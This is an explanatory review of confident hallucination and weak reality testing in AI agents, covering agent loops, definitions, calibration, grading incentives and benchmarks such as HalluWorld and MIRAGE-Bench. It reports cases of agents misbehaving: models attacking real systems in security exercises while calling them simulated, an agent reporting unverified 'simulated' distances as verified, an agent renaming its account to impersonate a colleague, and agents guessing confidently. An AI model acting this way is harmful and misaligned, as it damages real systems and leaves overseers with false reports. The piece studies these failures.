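# Confident hallucination and weak reality testing in AI agents: how they arise and how grounding checks, source constraints and contradiction monitors address them

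## What it means for an agent to be wrong about its situation

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by using software tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Its actions depend on beliefs about its situation, such as that a file exists, that the last command worked, that a message came from the user or that a website is real. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is false or unsupported by the evidence the model received. In an agent, a hallucination can be an action as well as a sentence. Reality testing should catch these errors by comparing a belief with the evidence and dropping the belief when the evidence goes against it.

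Here, an agent "believes" that a file exists if it speaks and acts on the assumption that it exists. The word implies nothing about whether the agent is conscious.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Take a user who wants a diagram added to a project's README file:

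1. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. It sends this text to the service that runs the model, and the service converts it into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words.
2. The model processes the tokens and produces new ones: some reasoning, then a request to run a tool, for instance a command that prints the README.
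3. The harness runs the command. It appends the reasoning, the request and the command's output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the whole lengthened prompt and chooses its next step.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. This message typically reports that the work is done, but nothing in the basic loop checks whether that is true.

The context is all the text available to the model at a given step. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that it arrives as a single stream of tokens containing instructions, web pages and the model's own reasoning. Tags divide the stream into roles such as user, assistant and tool, which are meant to determine how much authority each passage has, but the tags are also part of the stream. The outside world has no separate channel into the model, so a guess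 the model made ten steps ago is in the same text as the contents of a real file.

Theorists usually describe an agent that cannot observe the whole world as keeping a belief state, an estimate of the world that it updates after each observation. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use this model in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The agent plans from its belief state, acts on the plan, observes the result and updates the belief state. Most working agents keep no explicit belief state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the standard design as a model run repeatedly over a growing text log, and argues that it lacks a sufficient summary of what the history implies about the present. Without that summary, the model must work out again at every step what is now true, and an old mistake in the log can mislead it each time.

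The log cannot grow past the model's maximum context length. Near that limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the context with a summary, often written by the model itself. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter later. Its own coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops tool outputs that seem redundant. The summary can therefore keep a mistaken conclusion but omit the output that would have exposed it.

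Researchers infer what an agent takes to be true mainly from its chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It is readable but not fully reliable, and Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that it had inferred too much about its models' beliefs from this text. Activations are the internal numerical states a model computes, and researchers read them with probes, small classifiers that each learn to detect one piece of information. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained probes to recognise which role tag enclosed a token. They wrapped identical web text in each of five tags so that the probes could not rely on the wording. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

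### Defining hallucination

Suppose a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions would call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this case to argue that the word has no clear meaning until someone specifies which facts to check the answer against.

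The definition starts from a reference world, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the set of possible states, *H* is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and *R* is the set of rules for which states and histories are compatible. A view function, *V*, selects the part of this world that the model can observe for a given input *x*. A conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. Given these, a truth function *T* labels every claim *c* true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if and only if it contains at least one claim for which *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

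*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on this definition, gives the example of an agent that has to find a configuration file, which stores a program's settings. The state is the condition of the file system and the running processes. The history is the list of commands so far, the rules are those of the command shell, and the view is whatever the terminal has printed. Suppose the file is in a folder named "app".

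Suppose an agent is asked where a program's settings file is. With a full directory listing, it reads off the path and answers correctly. If the listing is cut off before the file appears, the agent may name the folder where similar programs usually keep their settings. The question and the file's location are the same in both cases, and only the agent's information differs. In a third case, the agent has a current listing that shows the file in "app" and an old log that places it in "backup", where it was before someone moved it. The agent now has the right answer available but can still get it wrong by trusting the log. "Backup" counts as a false answer, rather than just a different one, because the conflict policy is that a current observation overrides an old record.

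An action can also imply a false claim. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click "Submit". This is a hallucination because the click presupposes a button that does not exist. An agent that read the form correctly but chose a bad action would be making a planning error, and one that read it correctly but disregarded the goal would be failing to follow instructions. The distinction matters for repair because better information about the page would help only the agent that was wrong about the page.

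*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) judges an agent's action against its context, not against the world, and counts it as hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observations. Overstepping an instruction is therefore a hallucination under this definition, while Liu's group treats it as a separate kind of error. A deeper difference is that checking against the context and checking against the world can give different results, as in the configuration file example. An agent with a partial listing might guess the path and happen to be right, so its claim is true of the reference world even though it made the path up. An agent that has only the outdated log and repeats it is faithful to its context but wrong about the world. Both cases are worth catching, because the lucky guess shows a habit that will fail another time and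 the faithful error shows that the agent needed a fresher source. For agents, it is therefore more useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a claim or action that is false to the world or unsupported by the evidence.

### Four things an agent can be wrong about

The simplest errors are about general facts. For example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature answers Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. A web search would correct this error.

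An agent can also be wrong about the state of its environment, such as what is on the screen, what a file contains, or whether an action worked. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that has to send several coworkers their passwords through an office chat. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to switch to Mark Johnson's chat, but the click fails and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent assumes that it has switched and sends Mark's password to Mike.

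An agent can also be wrong about where information came from. For example, an agent planning a trip without a stated budget might assume 500 euros, then twenty steps later reject a hotel because "you set a limit of 500 euros". The figure may be sensible, but the user never gave it. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, warn that a model without this ability will treat its own mistakes as facts from the user. Rereading the context does not necessarily help, because the figure is there and the agent also needs to know who wrote it.

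Finally, an agent can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. For example, an office assistant might delete a few hundred customer accounts to test a script, believing that the live database is a practice copy. It could read every table correctly and still make this mistake, because a good copy looks much like the original. Serious cases include the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, some while writing that the internet they had reached was simulated.

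One of these errors can lead to another. For example, an agent records a wrong guess about a file in its log and later mistakes the guess for something it observed. It is then wrong about where the information came from as well as about the environment.

### Wrong, confident, unwilling to revise

Lin and colleagues include overconfidence in their definition of agent hallucination, but error and confidence are better treated separately. Whether a belief is wrong depends on the world, while confidence is the probability the model assigns to that belief. A model can therefore be wrong with low confidence or right with high confidence.

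A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many cases, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. One confident error does not prove bad calibration, just as one wet day does not discredit a forecaster who gave rain a 10% chance. Good calibration also does not make an agent competent. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent whose picture of a web page omits a "Submit" button that is there. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

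Unwillingness to revise is about what happens next, when contrary evidence arrives. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found a way to measure all three properties with one number. They interrupted agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form, with yes-or-no questions such as whether a key was in a box. (They call this probing, but it involves no classifier on activations.) For a question *q* after a history *h*, they took the model's raw scores for the two answers and computed

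β(*h*, *q*) = [score of yes − score of no, given *h*] − [score of yes − score of no, given no history].

The second bracket removes any general leaning towards yes or no on that question. They then multiplied β by +1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no. A positive result means the belief is right, and a negative one means it is wrong. The size of the result stands in for confidence, and its change after a new observation shows how much the agent has revised its belief.

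The team applied this measure to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored what it had just observed. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no firm view. After it acted but before it saw the result, the value turned strongly negative. The result moved the value slightly towards the truth, but it stayed negative. The agents had apparently expected their action to have a certain effect and still believed it had after seeing the outcome. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the log, the value became positive and the agents succeeded more often. Because the team selected only cases in which agents ignored their observations, the experiment shows how the failure unfolds but not how common it is.

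An agent can also correct one belief while keeping a related false one. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose written memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. A new observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, even after further observations showed the pot empty. "Unwilling" describes this pattern and does not imply a motive. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" when a model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that favour continuing what it is doing.

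### Why an agent's errors cost more

A reader can check a chatbot's wrong answer before using it, but an agent acts on its own wrong answer and then interprets the results as if that answer were correct.

Even rare errors are likely to spoil a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from a simple model in which an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself. It completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*, so its success rate falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693.

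This assumes that a mistake doesn't make later steps harder, which is untrue of some models. The team had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. That is encouraging, since most current agents do reason. But the test involved arithmetic errors, and reasoning may protect an agent less when the false belief is a premise of its reasoning.

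*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which that seems to have happened. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

The same study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. In 68 of them (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued as before. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The runs come from older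 public collections, and an AI model annotated them without a check of its agreement with human annotators. Because the sample includes only failures, it also cannot show how often agents recover. Still, missing information was not the main problem in most of these runs.

The study estimates that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Almost none of these runs touched a shared system, so they provide little evidence about damage to the outside world. The Alex Turner run did touch one, and restoring the agent's state would have left the account with its new name.

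## Hallucination with high confidence

A high-confidence hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that the model assigns a high probability or repeats when run again on the same input, regardless of how sure the claim sounds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", though the birthday is in autumn. The differences between the answers show that the model was guessing, even if any one of them alone could pass for a recalled fact.

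A model can hallucinate with high confidence whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. A model that lacks a fact may say so, which is not a hallucination, but it may also guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did, or repeat a popular misconception every time because it has learned it. A model that can produce the right answer may still give a wrong one with high probability. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is. Errors that combine knowledge with high certainty are especially hard to address, because neither teaching the model more facts nor monitoring it for uncertainty would remove them.

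The same distinctions apply to an agent that names a settings folder after seeing only part of a directory listing. It is guessing if it names a different folder on each rerun, and making a high-confidence error if it names the same wrong folder every time. The user normally sees only one run, so they cannot tell which of the two occurred.

### Measuring confidence

Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's first token. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure after skipping filler such as "The answer is". It ignores later tokens because they often have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. Once a model has written "Miley", "Cyrus" is almost certain to follow. A variant uses the difference in probability between the two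 most probable first tokens. Both measures depend on wording, since "polar bear" and "the polar bear" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

A model's stated confidence is the answer it gives when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". Any model that can write can state its confidence, but the answers are often unreliable. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, also scores models on how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most models had calibration errors above 70%. They add that a perfect calibration score would not rule out hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

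Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording. Researchers sample several answers to the same question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the samples spread across the groups:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *c* runs over the groups and *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in each. If ten samples agree, there is one group with *p* = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 even when all ten are wrong. If the samples split 5/3/2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula printed in both Simhi papers is instead the unweighted average of −ln *p* over the groups, which gives 1.17 for the same 5/3/2 split but is also 0 when every sample agrees.

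Token probability and semantic entropy measure how settled a model's output is. They are useful because settled outputs are more often true than unsettled ones, but neither compares the output with the world.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

The two Simhi papers study confident errors apart from ignorance by using questions that each model could demonstrably answer. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of factual questions, and collected six answers to each from every model. The model always picked the most probable token for one answer and sampled with some randomness for the other five. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly. In *HACK*, about two thirds of TriviaQA and one third of Natural Questions counted as known. The models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to fewer than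 6% of questions.

The researchers then repeated the questions the models knew the answers to, but with different openings. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a child's request for help with a school project and a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass. *HACK* added invented personas, instructions to be truthful, and ordinary requests that human raters judged neutral. The models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they knew. Instructions to be accurate did not prevent these errors. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

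To check whether the models really had the knowledge, the team used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. The vector was the difference between the average activations for correct answers and for errors. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and less than 8% of those on unknown ones. This gap supports the team's division of questions into known and unknown, although steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected.

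For each measure of certainty, the team set a threshold at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and used it to decide which errors were made with certainty. On the ordinary-sounding prompts, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were made with certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. With these prompts, the three base models (models without further training to follow instructions) wrongly answered only about 4% to 11% of the questions they knew, so errors made with certainty affected at most about 5% of known questions.

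However, the high-certainty errors overlapped between prompts more than chance would explain. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, those under the child's opening and those under the Bob story overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

Two features of the method probably inflate the range. First, "certain" means above a fitted threshold, which can be low. Simhi and colleagues list as an example the answer "species richness", whose first token had a probability of only 0.31. Second, exact matching rejects some defensible answers. The question behind that example asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the reference answer was "biodiversity", but many ecologists would prefer the model's answer. In another listed error, the model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she played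 in the 2018 remake. In *HACK* the team checked 40 errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct, so mislabelling is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

The models were Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and the larger Gemma-2-27B. All date from 2024 and are small by current standards. They answered from memory in a few tokens, without writing out reasoning or searching the web. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, so size did not help within this group. Instruction tuning made models more certain of their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

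### How training and grading reward guesses

The Simhi papers show that confident errors exist but do not establish their cause. Kalai and colleagues offer a general account of why models produce falsehoods instead of admitting that they do not know. One part of the account covers the first stage of training, and the other covers how models are graded.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Suppose that text contains no errors at all. A model trained on it can also serve as a classifier, if one treats every statement above a certain probability as valid and every other statement as false. Let *m* be the rate at which this classifier is wrong, on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random false ones. The model's own rate of producing falsehoods then obeys

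error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false responses, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is about 0.005. If nothing in the training text helps the model to tell a true date from a false one, *m* approaches one half and the bound approaches 100%. In a simplified setting, the team also proves that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely miss a country's capital, because the text repeats capitals many times.

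Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the second part of the argument is that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing factual errors.

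Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

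The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An abstention scores 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.6.

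The model should be told the rule because the right threshold for answering depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. A rule that states the stakes gives a model an incentive to guess at the acronym but hold back on the weight limit.

### Guesses or overconfidence?

Taken literally, this account explains guesses. A pretrained model that has never seen someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and ordinary grading encourages it to output one of them anyway. Semantic entropy would detect the guess because repeated answers would vary, as the three answers about Kalai's birthday did.

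The same grading could also lead a model to give the same guess every time. Suppose a model gives one answer a 40% chance of being right and two others 30% each. If it samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours a model that repeats its best guess, and the semantic entropy of that guess would be 0. Whether this explains the errors that actual models make with certainty is an open question, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are consistent with it. The tests, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, found the pretrained model well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs.

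More recently, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions, along with the scoring rule, to four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. The rule had some effect, since in all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues interpret the result as overconfidence, but the models could have got the same scores by estimating their chances correctly and applying the rule badly.

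The team also tried a simple safeguard without announcing any penalty. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. Calculated from the published scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14% for GPT-5, also by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A large part of these models' errors changed from one attempt to the next, as guesses do. The rest were mostly errors that the model made twice. Two attempts are a weak test, because an answer with a probability of one half will come up twice in a quarter of cases, but models much stronger than those in the Simhi experiments clearly still made errors that recur on resampling.

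The incentive to guess does not explain errors on known questions. A model that can answer correctly six times out of six gains nothing from a wrong answer, whether or not the grader penalises mistakes. These errors need another cause, such as the surrounding text affecting which answer the model retrieves. Simhi and colleagues regard the cause as unknown.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience benchmark to counter the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. A wrong answer lowers the main score by as much as a right answer raises it, which is the penalty rule with *t* = 0.5. An earlier version had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer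 a difficult question correctly.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

In late October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate also depends on the effort setting, since Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort.

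A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 10 correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong.

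Real models show a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers on about 12% of questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate therefore measures how readily a model answers when it should have abstained, and is a poor guide to how much it knows.

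The benchmark also doesn't measure confidence, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99. Nor does it show whether the model knew the answer. An error made despite knowing the answer, as in the Simhi experiments, is counted as a guess, and a lucky guess is counted as knowledge.

Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. These are OpenAI's own measurements and are not comparable with the figures from Artificial Analysis.

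### What a confidence threshold can catch

A developer can turn any of these measures into a safeguard by letting the agent answer or act only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. This works well against guesses. For example, an agent that names three different folders in ten attempts has no basis for editing a file in any of them, and it could list the directory again first. One form of contradiction monitor continuously compares samples in this way.

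The threshold also rejects some right answers, because they can have low confidence too. When Gemini 3 Pro abstained on inconsistent answers, its wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For an agent, each needless abstention means an interruption or a further check, which is worthwhile before it deletes a database but probably not before it opens a file.

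The penalty rule helps to set the threshold only if the agent's confidence figures are accurate. Suppose the penalty for a wrong action is nine times the reward for a right one, so the agent should act only when it is at least 90% confident. If an overconfident agent reports 90% when its real chance of success is 70%, the expected result is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0, which is worse than the zero from not running the agent at all.

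Safeguards that filter answers by confidence miss errors above their threshold. Simhi and colleagues tested safeguards based on token probability, the diversity of sampled answers and the average unpredictability of those answers, and all of them missed a substantial share of high-certainty errors. In *HACK*, confidence-based methods performed well on hallucinations overall but much worse on high-certainty ones. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Probes trained on the model's activations performed best, and training them on extra examples of high-certainty errors improved the results by 1% to 5%, but many of these errors still went undetected.

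Resampling changes the model's random choices but not its context, so if an agent's context contains a false statement, every sample starts from it. Trivia questions do not capture this further problem. An agent that has only the outdated log from the configuration-file example will probably answer "backup" ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of 0. An agent can become just as sure that a real network is a simulation if its context contains a false statement to that effect.

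## False beliefs about files, screens and completed actions

Suppose an agent has to change the port number in a settings file and restart a server. It may misread the file and take 8080 for 8000. It may read the number correctly, change it, and go on using the old one twenty steps later. It may expect the server to pick up the change while running, when this server reads its settings only at startup. It may send the restart command and assume it worked, overlooking the error message. If the command to print the file returns nothing, the agent may instead describe what such files usually contain.

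These mistakes need different fixes. Closer reading would correct the misread port number but not the mistaken belief about when the server loads its settings.

### Seeing, remembering and predicting

Liu and colleagues built the HalluWorld benchmark to find out which of these errors models still make. It uses three kinds of environment whose true state is recorded. A model sees part of the environment and answers questions in a fixed format, such as yes or no, a number or a position. A program then compares the answer with the record, so nobody has to judge it.

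- The gridworlds are 33 small game levels with keys, doors, fires and floods, which the model receives as text. They come with 839 questions.
- The chess positions start from real puzzles. The program plays 14 random legal moves from each, so that the model cannot rely on games it has seen before, and there are about 350 questions.
- The terminal logs record GPT-4o-mini working on 110 software tasks at a command line. The team chose this older, weaker model because its clumsy work leaves more stale and scattered evidence. The 529 questions each come with a log of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 characters.

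Perception questions ask about something directly visible. Memory questions require tracking a value over several observations, and causal questions ask what an action did or would do. Uncertainty questions test whether the model identifies when the evidence does not support a definite answer. Compound questions combine evidence from several places. The table gives the share of wrong answers for two models using extended thinking, in which they write out long reasoning before answering.

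| Question type | Gridworld, GPT-5.5 | Gridworld, Opus 4.6 | Chess, GPT-5.5 | Chess, Opus 4.6 | Terminal, GPT-5.5 | Terminal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Causal | 25.3% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 48.0% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | 3.4% | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 39.4% |
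| Compound | 2.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

In the gridworlds, both models almost always correctly identified what was in front of them but got a quarter of the causal questions wrong. In one pair of levels, the agent sets off a chain of effects that opens a gate. The effects are permanent in one level, but in the other the gate locks again once the agent takes the key away. Although a notice board states which rule applies, GPT-5.5 got 37.5% of the questions wrong in the permanent version and 17.5% in the other. Predictive accuracy also varied by mechanism. Opus 4.6 made no mistakes about which tiles a rising flood would leave passable, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.3% of those questions wrong.

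All nine causal levels used the same text format, a description that includes past observations, while the perception levels used two other formats. The difference in format could therefore explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because Opus 4.6 did well on some memory levels that used the same format as the causal levels.

One of those memory levels tests whether models rely on outdated values. A river carries objects along at a fixed speed, a board shows where they started, and the model must work out where they are now. GPT-5.5 got 10.0% of the questions wrong after six steps and 22.9% after nine, by which time one object had also dried out. Liu and colleagues report that models tended to use the old positions shown on the board.

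More reasoning did not help with the causal questions in the gridworlds. Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1% without extended thinking to 25.2% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 19.7% to 24.0%, and to 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states. But GPT-5.5 stayed at about 25% at every setting in the gridworlds, and in chess its error rate on causal questions fell from 43.0% without reasoning to 1.0% with it. Reasoning may have been more useful in chess because a player can work out a move exactly from rules that the training data cover thoroughly, while the gridworld rules are partly invented.

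The terminal results reverse the order of difficulty. GPT-5.5 got fewer than 1% of the causal questions wrong but 23.1% of the uncertainty questions. In one log, the agent had to train an adapter, a small add-on to a language model. Its script crashed twice, then ran and saved an adapter file. But the script contained no training step and used the training data only to count the examples. One uncertainty question asks whether the saved adapter contains anything learned from the data. The log shows that it does not, but a hasty reader would answer yes because the file exists and the last command succeeded.

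Liu and colleagues also sorted the terminal questions by the mistake each was meant to provoke:

- 187 target stale values.
- 110 target a failure to connect different parts of the log.
- 107 target claims that go beyond the evidence.
- 104 target wrong causes.
- 21 target remembered facts about software that differ from what the terminal shows.

Error rates are reported only by question type, so only the uncertainty column directly measures a single kind of mistake. Reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy in that column. GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of the uncertainty questions correctly with no reasoning, 76.9% at the medium setting and 84.3% at the high setting.

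The terminal labels are less reliable than the others because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and reference answers from file-system records and also rated which were clear enough to keep. This may favour OpenAI's models, which took the top three places. The models were reading another agent's log, so the test does not measure how readily they would give up their own mistaken beliefs.

Another gridworld experiment tested models in conditions closer to an agent's. The models answered questions partway through a walk, seeing each action and its result in turn, and then answered questions about the same states without the walk. GPT-5.4-mini chose the moves for all of them. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4% during the walk and 40.7% without it. Four other models did 3 to 4 percentage points better with the walk, and none did significantly worse. Seeing the results of actions therefore seems to help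 some models keep track of the current state. But on tours through several rooms, error rates rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points with each fifth of the route.

### Acting on a false picture

A model can answer a question about the screen correctly and still act as if the screen showed something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested actions in MIRAGE-Bench. They ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for steps where the context contained both a trap and enough evidence to avoid it. They froze the context at each of these steps and asked each model for its next action. An AI judge, o4-mini, rated the action as faithful, incomplete (such as more aimless searching) or hallucinated.

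The password example described earlier is one of these frozen steps. Across all cases where an action did not have its expected effect, GPT-4o hallucinated 38.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20.5%. When the goal was impossible, such as filling in a field that the form does not have, the rates were higher, at 59.3% and 45.7%. Pop-up advertisements and surveys never misled GPT-4o but misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15% of cases.

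Some agents also made up facts to keep a conversation going. In one scenario, an agent asked a colleague for a list of the people at a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised the meeting. The agent's context did not include the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training for open-ended chat encourages models to fill such gaps, though they did not test this.

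These rates describe 2024 and early 2025 models at points chosen because agents tend to fail there, so they do not show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. They are also approximate, since the judge gave the same rating as human annotators in about 76% of 160 sampled cases.

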